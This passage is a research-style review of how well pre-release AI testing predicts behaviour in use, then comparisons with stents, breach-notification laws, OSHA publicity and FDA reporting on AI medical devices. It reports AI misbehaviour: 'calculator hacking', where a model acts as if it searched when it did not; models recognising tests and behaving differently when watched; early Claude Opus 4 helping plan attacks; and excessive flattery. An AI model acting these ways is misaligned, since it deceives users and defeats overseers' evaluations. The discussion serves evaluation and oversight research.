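The simulation was also good at predicting whether a misbehavior would become more or less common. Among the larger changes that both methods could forecast, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. The older method, testing with challenging prompts, got it right in 7 of 13, about the same as chance. This is a poor result, since a developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know at least whether it is better or worse than the last one.

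The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the software that replayed the conversations and the live product. They estimate that the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the software had copied the product perfectly. They suspect one part of the software, which they have since corrected.

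The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, which is a strength. However, the forecasts used an improvement to the method that OpenAI made after releasing the model, so they are better evidence of what the method can do than of what OpenAI knew at release.

Even an accurate forecast can go out of date. For a typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changes the standing instructions it gives a model after release. Simulations can also include too few conversations to reveal rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

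Products that act on files and websites are harder to simulate. An unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model invent the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a third model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code and other records, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation was therefore realistic, at least to another AI model, but the study has much less evidence on how well it predicts misbehavior in these settings.

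### How much of this outsiders can check

Everyone who wrote this study works at OpenAI, and they used OpenAI's graders on OpenAI's logs. In a companion post, OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about how models behave often depends on data that only the labs have.

Williams and colleagues tested a possible way around this using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more.

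An outsider could therefore make a rough forecast without OpenAI's help. But outsiders usually can't read the model's full reasoning, which graders use to detect deception and similar misbehavior. Without it, forecasts for those categories were off by an average factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though that difference could be due to chance. Outsiders also couldn't check their forecasts, because the actual rates come from the private logs. If a company published its own forecasts before release and the measured rates afterward, outsiders could hold it to those forecasts, though they would still have to trust both numbers.

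### A sepsis alarm that hospitals could check

Hospitals can check a developer's test results more easily than chatbot users can, because they have records of what happened to each patient. Epic, a company that sells software for medical records, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. In its documents, Epic reported that the model scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a common measure of accuracy, which is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

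In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before turning the model on.

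*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), a newer study at the same university, suggests where some of the difference came from. Across about 77,000 hospital stays, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to roughly half, the same as guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. When doctors order a blood test for infection, the order appears in the patient's record, and the model could use it as a clue.

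The same model can look excellent or useless depending on which moments in a patient's care the evaluator includes. A vendor can get the better figure without cheating by testing on complete records, but a doctor needs the warning before those records exist. Both studies come from one university, and the model may do better elsewhere, but a hospital that relied on the vendor's score could not have known whether it would do better there.

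### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a sepsis model, a language model can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues measured this by giving GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own conversations and asking whether each was a test or real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were often obvious, such as questions written like an exam.

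The researchers also measured how often the model reasoned about how someone was overseeing or grading it. It did so in 62% to 76% of traditional alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. Those tests therefore mostly measure how the model behaves while reasoning about oversight or grading, which it almost never does with ordinary users.

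Newer models seem at least as likely to suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from the leading developers before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

That figure shows how often the model suspected a test, but a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring the effect on behavior. The company examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and, in 43% of transcripts, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. But the forum user cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*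 that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much. Until a developer measures that, outsiders can't correct its results for the effect, and a clean result from a suspicious model is hard to interpret.

Simulation with real conversations is a promising remedy because GPT-5.2 rarely identified it as a test, but it works only for situations that users have already produced. A test of whether a model would help with a coup or sabotage its own developer usually has to be staged, and a capable model may detect that.

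### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

Outsiders can also reduce reliance on a developer's word by reading its evidence. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

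METR's reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither. METR made small changes after the company's comments but didn't change its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. Its main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Its main reason for agreeing therefore gets weaker as models become more capable.

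The reviewers thought much less of the methods, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They weren't confident that Anthropic's approach would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic admits some of the weaknesses, and its list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

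The review gives METR's informed judgment of a document and doesn't measure how often the models misbehaved in use. Later in the year, METR got much closer access to Anthropic to study a different question, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Readers of the report have METR's account as well as Anthropic's, but they have to trust METR about the redacted evidence.

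### Faults that tests catch

A defender of internal testing could fairly object that all of these comparisons count only failures that remained after release and omit those that engineers found and removed beforehand. If a developer's tests catch 95 faults out of 100, a study of the released product can count only the other five.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to its system card, the company's published report on the model's testing, early versions were far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up, and would, for instance, help plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. It put them back, trained the model further and reported that it had largely solved the problem before release. Incident reports would have revealed the problem only after release,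 when it could already have harmed people.

Tests can also find a fault that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found it when they later ran their automatic audit on a simulated release of that model. OpenAI would have known about it before release if it had used the method at the time. This is one fairly common misbehavior, found in hindsight, so it is weak evidence that the audit would catch others. Some faults still get past testing, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025.

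### Whether anyone would have reported these errors

None of this research compares developers that have a legal duty to report errors with developers that don't, so it can't show whether such a duty would have closed the gap between test results and behaviour in use. In the two clearest cases, the research shows that people found the gap by means other than error reports.

When the sepsis alarm fails to go off, a doctor sees a patient getting sicker, which is common in hospitals, and may never think of the alarm. Wong and colleagues found the problem by comparing the model's scores with the outcomes of tens of thousands of stays. Calculator hacking is even less likely to produce a complaint, since a user who gets a correct sum has no reason to ask how the model worked it out. OpenAI found it by searching its logs. Under a law that requires a report only after serious harm, calculator hacking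 would probably never have been reported, and a few sepsis cases might have been reported without revealing that the alarm missed two patients in three.

A duty to monitor would have had a better chance, because it makes the developer collect data on cases nobody complains about. The OpenAI study also gives some reason to think monitoring and testing complement each other. Its simulated tests replay conversations from earlier releases, and they predicted misbehavior better with recent conversations than with old public ones. However, no law required OpenAI to collect that data, and a developer releasing its first chatbot would have no earlier conversations to replay.

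## Natural experiments from stents, data breaches and workplace safety

Duties to report AI errors are too recent for natural experiments, so the closest comparisons come from older rules on other products. Those rules differ for reasons that often have little to do with how safe each product or firm already was, although governments didn't assign the rules to firms at random.

### The same stents under two sets of rules

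A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that a doctor inserts into a narrowed heart artery to keep it open. The FDA requires evidence that a new stent is safe and effective, which usually means a randomized trial with thousands of patients. In the European Union, manufacturers applied to private companies called notified bodies, which usually accepted smaller and cheaper trials. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied the effects of this difference using monthly data from 2004 to 2013 for 372 hospitals in the United States and 416 in five European countries.

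European doctors had 39 stents to choose from on average, while American doctors had 11. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe 10 months earlier on average. But European doctors had less published evidence about the stents they implanted. Manufacturers had published a trial for 20% of the devices sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of FDA-approved devices. Trials of the Europe-only devices typically had 280 patients, compared with 1,313 for FDA-approved devices.

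Europe and the United States differ in many other ways, so Grennan and Town mainly compare stents within Europe. Some stents were already on sale there while their manufacturers ran the large trials that the FDA required, and European doctors could follow the results in journals and at conferences. Other stents had no such trial. If doctors learned from the trials, their use of the first group should have become steadier as results came in. It should also have grown, since doctors tend to avoid products they are unsure about.

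That is roughly what happened. Over two years, the variation in use fell by more than half for stents in American trials, but by only about 15% for the others. Use of the trial stents, relative to the number of patients who received no stent, rose to 2.7 times its initial level, compared with 1.6 times for the others. Doctors could also learn from a trial to avoid a stent. Early results for the CoStar stent were promising, but its share of the European market collapsed after the full trial showed that it worked less well than existing stents.

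The main threat to this comparison is that manufacturers chose which stents to enter in American trials. They picked better ones, which doctors used more from the start. But at launch, use varied by similar amounts within each group, so doctors seem to have had just as much to learn about the stents without American trials. Grennan and Town also looked at angioplasty balloons, which face similar rules in both regions, and found no sign of the same learning.

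The results are noisy. In the simple comparison, the differences between the two groups in growth and variation are not statistically significant, so the conclusion depends partly on a fuller model of how doctors choose stents, which uses more of the data.

### What doctors learned from ordinary use

In that model, European doctors learned a lot from the American trials and almost nothing from ordinary use. (Within the margin of error, they could have learned up to about a quarter as much from a month of use as from a month of trials.) Hospitals implanted these stents for years, but nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and how the patient did afterward. A doctor whose patient came back with a blocked artery couldn't tell whether the stent was worse than others or the patient was unlucky.

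Grennan and Town then estimate how much testing would have been best. They measure surplus, which is what stents are worth to patients beyond their price, plus the manufacturers' profits. More testing before release could have raised European surplus by 3% to 7%, and the best trials would have lasted 16 or 17 months longer than the EU required. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

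Europe had some reason to test less, because it could learn from American trials without paying for them. When Grennan and Town account for that benefit, the gain from more European testing shrinks by more than half, and it could be zero at the low end of their estimates. They estimate that European surplus would have fallen by 6.4% if the United States had reduced its requirements to the European level.

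### When monitoring can replace a trial

Grennan and Town also consider what would happen if doctors could learn from ordinary use. In the most favorable case, doctors learn as much from monitoring after approval as from a trial, and the monitoring costs nothing extra. Regulators then have no reason to require trials beyond what the EU already demanded, and welfare rises by 15% to 18%. For the United States, they estimate the gain at up to $576 million a year. As monitoring becomes less informative, the best length for trials before release increases.

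Town told Knowledge at Wharton that if regulators could get better information after release, they could relax the requirements before it and let devices reach patients sooner. This is the clearest support in the research for letting later monitoring replace earlier testing, but monitoring can replace some testing only if its data are nearly as good as a trial's.

Reports of bad outcomes don't meet that condition by themselves. Suppose an authority receives 50 reports of blocked arteries for stent A and 20 for stent B. If 1,000 patients received A and 200 received B, the rate is higher for B, at 10% compared with 5% for A. Even then, B might be the better stent if doctors saved it for their most difficult cases. In a trial, the researchers know how many patients received each stent and follow all of them, including the ones who do well. They also assign stents at random, so difficult cases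 end up in both groups.

One advantage of monitoring is that it can cover far more people than a trial. By the rule of three, a trial of 1,313 patients with no cases of a particular harm can't exclude a rate as high as about 1 in 440. Grennan and Town accept that real-world use might reveal rare events that a trial would miss.

The study's most favorable case also keeps the basic checks that both regions required. Every stent in the data had gone through those checks, so the study can't show what would happen without them. It supports shortening trials when monitoring is good, but not releasing untested products.

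### Devices that the FDA stopped checking so closely

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and has already relaxed its requirements for some established types by moving them to a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared device types that moved with similar types that didn't, before and after the change.

When the FDA moved devices from the highest class to the middle one, which usually ended the need for new clinical trials, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140% to 315%. Serious adverse events also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. When the FDA moved devices from the middle class to the lowest, where devices generally need no approval, serious adverse events fell.

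Rogers attributes the fall partly to lawsuits. Manufacturers could often defend themselves in court by pointing to FDA clearance, and those without it had to worry more about being careless. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which have more to lose in court because they can't escape damages as easily through bankruptcy. A later round of changes, made after firms had already lost this defense, had no detectable effect on safety. This fits Henry and colleagues' prediction that approval can be more lenient where firms face liability.

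These results concern liability and technical standards, so a duty to report may not have the same effect. They also depend on adverse-event reports, which manufacturers may be more reluctant to file if they fear lawsuits. But Rogers also found more safety research in patents after the second kind of change, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real. The evidence for higher-risk devices is weaker. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, described the adverse-event results for these devices in an earlier draft of Rogers's paper as mixed and "somewhat noisy".

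Rogers also found that relaxing the rules early, while people are still discovering how a type of device fails, can raise risk. The safety gains came mainly from mature devices, whose faults engineers already understood.

### Breach laws and identity theft

Data breach laws are closer to a duty to report errors. California's law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every American state required organizations to tell people when someone had stolen or exposed their personal data. Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare changes in states with a law to changes in states still without one.

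The method is called difference-in-differences. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) gives an example that compares two states. Reports of identity theft in Colorado fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people after it adopted a notification law, while reports in New Mexico, which had no such law, rose from 83 to 87.5. This implies that Colorado's law prevented 8 reports per 100,000 people, but only if Colorado would otherwise have followed the same trend as New Mexico.

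*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) applied this method to all 50 states from 2002 to 2009. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. A draft of the paper estimated a 5.7% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%, so the effect could have been fairly small.

The study's main weakness is that its data came from victims who complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. A new law may make people more aware of identity theft and so more likely to complain, which would hide part of the law's benefit. Romanosky and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting newspaper articles about identity theft in each state. They also found no sign that states with more identity theft had passed laws sooner, which would have made the comparison misleading.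 They couldn't tell whether firms had improved their security or customers had protected themselves, for example by freezing their credit.

Kesari repeated the test with a newer method and about two decades of data. For each state that adopted a rule, he constructed a weighted average of other states that had closely followed its trend beforehand, and used that as the comparison. He also separated the parts of the laws:

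| Rule | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Firms must notify a state regulator | 9.6% lower |
| Firms must notify consumers by a fixed deadline | 9.3% lower |
| Firms must notify credit reporting agencies | 7.7% lower |
| Basic duty to notify consumers | 5.6% lower |
| Consumers can sue | 3.4% lower |
| Firms must disclose even low-risk breaches | about 5% higher |

The first row is the best evidence here that it matters whether an authority receives the report. The last row suggests that reporting thresholds can be too low. It is unclear why disclosing more would increase identity theft, but people who receive too many notices may stop reading them.

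Spillovers between states are the main threat to these estimates. A national retailer that improves its security because of a law in California also protects its customers in Nevada. Nevada then has less identity theft than it would have had without California's law, so the comparison understates the law's effect. Results also varied widely from state to state, and reported identity theft rose in some states after they adopted a law.

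### Whether firms prevented more breaches

Less identity theft doesn't prove that firms became more careful. A question closer to internal testing is whether a duty to disclose breaches makes firms prevent more of them. Two studies using difference-in-differences reached opposite answers. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no later fall in misuse of the data. They interpret this as precise evidence that the laws had no effect, rather than a failure to detect one.

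*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports a significant fall in breaches after the laws took effect. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and fix weaknesses in their IT controls. These steps look like real changes in prevention, and they don't depend on how many breaches firms disclosed.

Breach counts are a poor test of a disclosure law because the law also changes how many breaches are reported. Romanosky and colleagues point out that many breaches enter the statistics only once firms have to disclose them. If a law halves the number of breaches but doubles the share that firms disclose, the published number stays the same. A measured fall is therefore more convincing evidence that the law works, although a firm can also reduce its count by not looking for breaches. Judging an AI reporting law by the number of incidents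 reported has the same problem.

Supporters of breach laws often assume that firms will take more care because they fear losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this using the 2014 theft of 56 million card numbers from the hardware chain Home Depot. A journalist revealed the breach, apparently before the company knew about it. The researchers compared 188 stores that had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles with 114 that didn't, reasoning that angry customers would leave only if they had somewhere else to go.

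They found no evidence of lost revenue over the following weeks, but their sales estimate is imprecise, and a 15% fall at the stores with a nearby rival would also fit the data. Their estimate for visits is more precise and makes a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. The study covers one company and one breach, and a comparison between stores can't detect customers staying away from all of them equally. Still, a developer that expects customers to forgive an error has less reason to fear disclosing it.

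### Publicity that changed the neighbors

The strongest effect in this research comes from workplace safety. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standardized how it issued press releases about employers with serious violations. Most regional offices began to issue one whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, and the others used a $45,000 threshold. After OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, the local newspaper ran the story on the day of the press release.

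A workplace with $41,000 in fines is probably much like one with $39,000, but only the first would get an OSHA press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to study how publicity affected other employers. A press release about one employer led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers, which also had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does.

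That last figure depends heavily on the conversion method, since Johnson estimated at least 40 in a 2017 draft. A more basic problem is that OSHA staff knew the cutoff, even though employers didn't. If inspectors raised the fines of employers they thought especially bad, workplaces just above the cutoff would differ from those just below. This is less worrying because the study measures what happened at other workplaces nearby.

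The improvement appeared only where unions were strong. Johnson attributes this to workers using the news to demand safer conditions, and to employers acting early to avoid such demands. According to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, local newspaper coverage also made the press releases more effective. Publicity seems to work when it reaches people who can put pressure on the firm, which may be why Home Depot's customers had less effect.

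These press releases described violations that inspectors had found, so an employer couldn't avoid a press release by staying quiet. A developer that has to report its own errors can avoid publicity by not reporting them. If an authority published every report with the developer's name on it, the threat of publicity might encourage more testing but also discourage reporting. Johnson's study measures only the first effect.

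### How far the results carry over to AI

A stent stays the same after approval and does one job. The trials that Grennan and Town studied typically followed patients for 12 months. The four OpenAI model releases that Williams and colleagues studied all came out within about seven months, so a year of data on one of them would mostly describe a product the company had already replaced. Such data can still be useful, as the replayed conversations in that study show.

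A chatbot also has too many uses for a single measure of success. Cardiologists broadly agree on what a good stent does, and can count deaths, heart attacks and repeat procedures. Someone monitoring a general-purpose assistant would need one set of outcomes for medical questions, another for legal advice and more for other uses. A reporting system might produce evidence nearly as good as a trial's for the dosing assistant, but be nearly useless for a chatbot that answers the same questions among millions of others.

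In other ways, AI developers are better placed than stent manufacturers. They can record every answer, and they can randomly assign users to one of two versions and compare the results. Random assignment would prevent the kind of bias that arises when doctors save one stent for difficult cases. But the company behind the dosing assistant knows only what dose the assistant recommended. A hospital may have a record of whether the child recovered, but linking that record to the company's data would raise privacy problems.

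Grennan and Town warn against applying their numbers to other products without care. In their calculations, if the quality of new stents had been twice as uncertain, the best trials would have been slightly longer and the gain from them about twice as large. This suggests more testing for AI, whose effects are often hard to predict. But if trials had been only a fifth as informative, extending them would have gained almost nothing. Since developers' tests can miss how a model behaves in use, better tests may help more than longer ones. Rogers's finding about mature devices does little to support relaxing checks on the newest models, though it might apply to simple AI tools with well-understood faults.

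Breach laws resemble AI reporting laws more closely, because they apply to firms with many customers and often require a report to an authority. But a breach is easier to recognize than a bad answer, and a person who hears about a breach can freeze their credit. Kesari thinks the most effective rules work mainly by helping consumers protect themselves. A confidential report about a chatbot's error wouldn't help users protect themselves unless the authority or the developer warned them.

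Workplace safety may be the weakest comparison. OSHA inspects less than 1% of the workplaces it covers each year, and employers learned from its press releases about nearby problems they might otherwise never have heard of. The leading AI developers are few and already watch each other closely, so they would often learn little from publicity about another developer's error. Large business customers might put pressure on developers, as unions did on employers, if they can easily switch to a competitor.

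A direct test for AI would compare how much prevention developers do before and after a reporting law takes effect. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) made a similar comparison for California's breach law, using records of when 213,810 companies updated their web server software. A test for AI would need records of how many tests each developer ran before release and how long it spent on them. It would also need developers the law doesn't cover, which may be hard to find because the largest ones sell the same model almost everywhere.

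## Reporting records for AI medical devices and automated vehicles

Makers of AI medical devices have had to report problems to the FDA for years, and makers of automated vehicles have had to report crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 2021. Competing companies in each sector have much the same duty, so there is no good comparison group. This makes the records weaker evidence of cause and effect than the research on stents and breach laws, but they are about AI products, and most of them are public.

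### Who has to report a device problem

A manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody, if the same malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury the next time. Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics have narrower duties, and doctors' offices have none. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives the deadlines, which run from the day the manufacturer or facility becomes aware of the event:

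| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

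Suppose the dosing assistant were a regulated device and a pharmacist caught a doubled dose. The company would have to report this near miss within 30 days of hearing about it, because the next child might become seriously ill. But the hospital wouldn't have to tell anyone, so the company might never hear about it. If someone did complain, the company's own staff would decide whether it met the reporting threshold.

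The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database, which also includes voluntary reports from doctors and patients.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 FDA-cleared AI devices, an average of just over one report per device.

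Most of the reports concern very few products. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. That is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown by product type, in which the top four types account for 82%. Either way, the database contains almost nothing about most AI devices. The two products with the most reports are not necessarily the worst, since, as Babic and colleagues point out, their manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting.

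About 91% of the reports describe malfunctions. Only two are classified as deaths. Both people used the glucose monitor, and both reports indicate that the device wasn't to blame. Another report concerns a heart scan analysis that wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, filed it as an injury, then investigated and found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

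Readers often can't tell from a report whether the AI was involved. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108 (25%). Another 148 (34%) didn't include enough information to decide.

An Australian study of 266 reports suggests that the main problem often lies outside the algorithm. According to Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% of the events involved trouble acquiring the data that the AI needed, while 11% involved problems with the device itself, including its algorithm. Patients were harmed in 16% of the events, and mistakes in how people used the devices were more prominent in those events than in the rest. A developer testing its algorithm on clean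 data would miss both the data acquisition problems and the user mistakes.

The reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 that Babic and colleagues examined gives the location of the event, 32% omit its date, and 30% omit the occupation of the person who reported it. Reports on other devices have similar but smaller gaps. The gaps matter more for AI because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another whose patients differ from those in its training data. An investigator who doesn't know where the failures happened can't look for that pattern.

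Better forms would fix some of this, but some failures don't show up in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been right, since it implied a 20% chance of that. But if the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, even though no individual doctor has seen a malfunction. The sepsis alarm had a fault of this general kind.

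### A surgical system before and after AI

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, its maker at the time, added machine learning in 2021, after the system had been on sale for about three years. Reports from before and after the change can be compared, though the comparison may not isolate the effect of the AI. The FDA received eight reports about the system in the three years before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. A Reuters investigation, published in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted at least 100 reports since the change, with at least 10 people injured by November 2025. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

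Allowing for the longer second period, reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, roughly nine times as many. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

Only the number of reports is public. If, hypothetically, surgeons used the system four times as often after 2021 and hospitals became twice as likely to report a problem, reports would rise eightfold even if the system's failure rate stayed the same. Without the real figures, nobody outside the company can rule this out. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, told Reuters that the reports show only that a surgeon was using it when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

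One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to the product. Acclarent denies the suit's allegations, and a court order keeps the supporting documents private. If the claim is true, a lawyer with the power to demand documents learned something about internal testing that was not in 100 incident reports.

The same investigation found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming. The FDA also needs staff to interpret the reports, and current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one important unit had left or lost their jobs in early 2025.

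### Recalls and missing clinical tests

Recalls are stronger evidence of a problem than reports are, because someone has decided that the problem needs fixing. Researchers can also compare recalls with the evidence the FDA had when it cleared the device. Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k). According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), a manufacturer using this route has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. It doesn't have to run a prospective trial on patients.

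*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices.

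That last number describes how early the recalls came, and it doesn't mean that AI devices are twice as likely to be unsafe. In their first year, 96.6% of the devices had no recall. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that AI devices had lower rates of recalls and adverse events than other 510(k) devices. Manufacturers of AI devices may also release software fixes without calling them recalls, and Lee and colleagues couldn't count those.

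Lee and colleagues found that devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Clinical validation here means a test on patient data, either from existing records or in a new trial. The comparison adjusts for medical specialty, period of clearance and type of company. Devices from publicly traded companies had even higher odds of a recall, which Lee and colleagues think may reflect pressure from investors to release products faster.

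A second paper, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between the lack of a clinical study and recalls. It followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. They had recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but also 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware and only 2.1% of those that are software alone. After adjusting for such differences, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% for a typical device without a clinical study and 3.7% for the same device with one, and the margins of error overlap almost completely.

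So better testing before release may prevent some recalls, though a careful manufacturer might both run a clinical study and build a better device. Neither study supports the idea that monitoring after release has made clinical tests unnecessary.

Ren and colleagues' data also allow a rough check on whether incident reports lead to recalls. The researchers looked for problems with each device in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both, compared with 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither. This difference may overstate how well reports predict recalls, because a European notice announces a manufacturer's corrective action and may describe the recall itself. The 22 recalls for which the researchers found no earlier or later report make up just over half of the total. This suggests that manufacturers discover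 many faults without a public incident report, although some reports may have used a different product name.

### Approving future updates in advance

Unlike a stent maker, the manufacturer of an AI device may want to retrain its model every few months. Ordinarily, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application to the FDA. Since the end of 2022, American law has let manufacturers skip that application for changes covered by a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device.

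FDA guidance from December 2024 describes a three-part plan in which the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release a change without applying again, as long as the change is on the list and passes the agreed tests.

For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it twice a year on recent patients. The plan could require each new version to catch 80% of sepsis cases in 5,000 hospital stays kept out of the training data. It could count only warnings given before doctors suspected sepsis, to avoid the problem researchers found at the University of Michigan. After each update, the maker might check the same percentage in every hospital and go back to the old version wherever the new one caught less than 75%.

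The last step ties approval to monitoring. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they will monitor updated devices in real use, and the law lets the agency require them to notify it if a device doesn't work as the plan intended. Manufacturers can then use data from real use in the next round of training and testing. The FDA agrees to all of this before release, whereas under an ordinary reporting duty the manufacturer decides what, if anything, to do with the reports.

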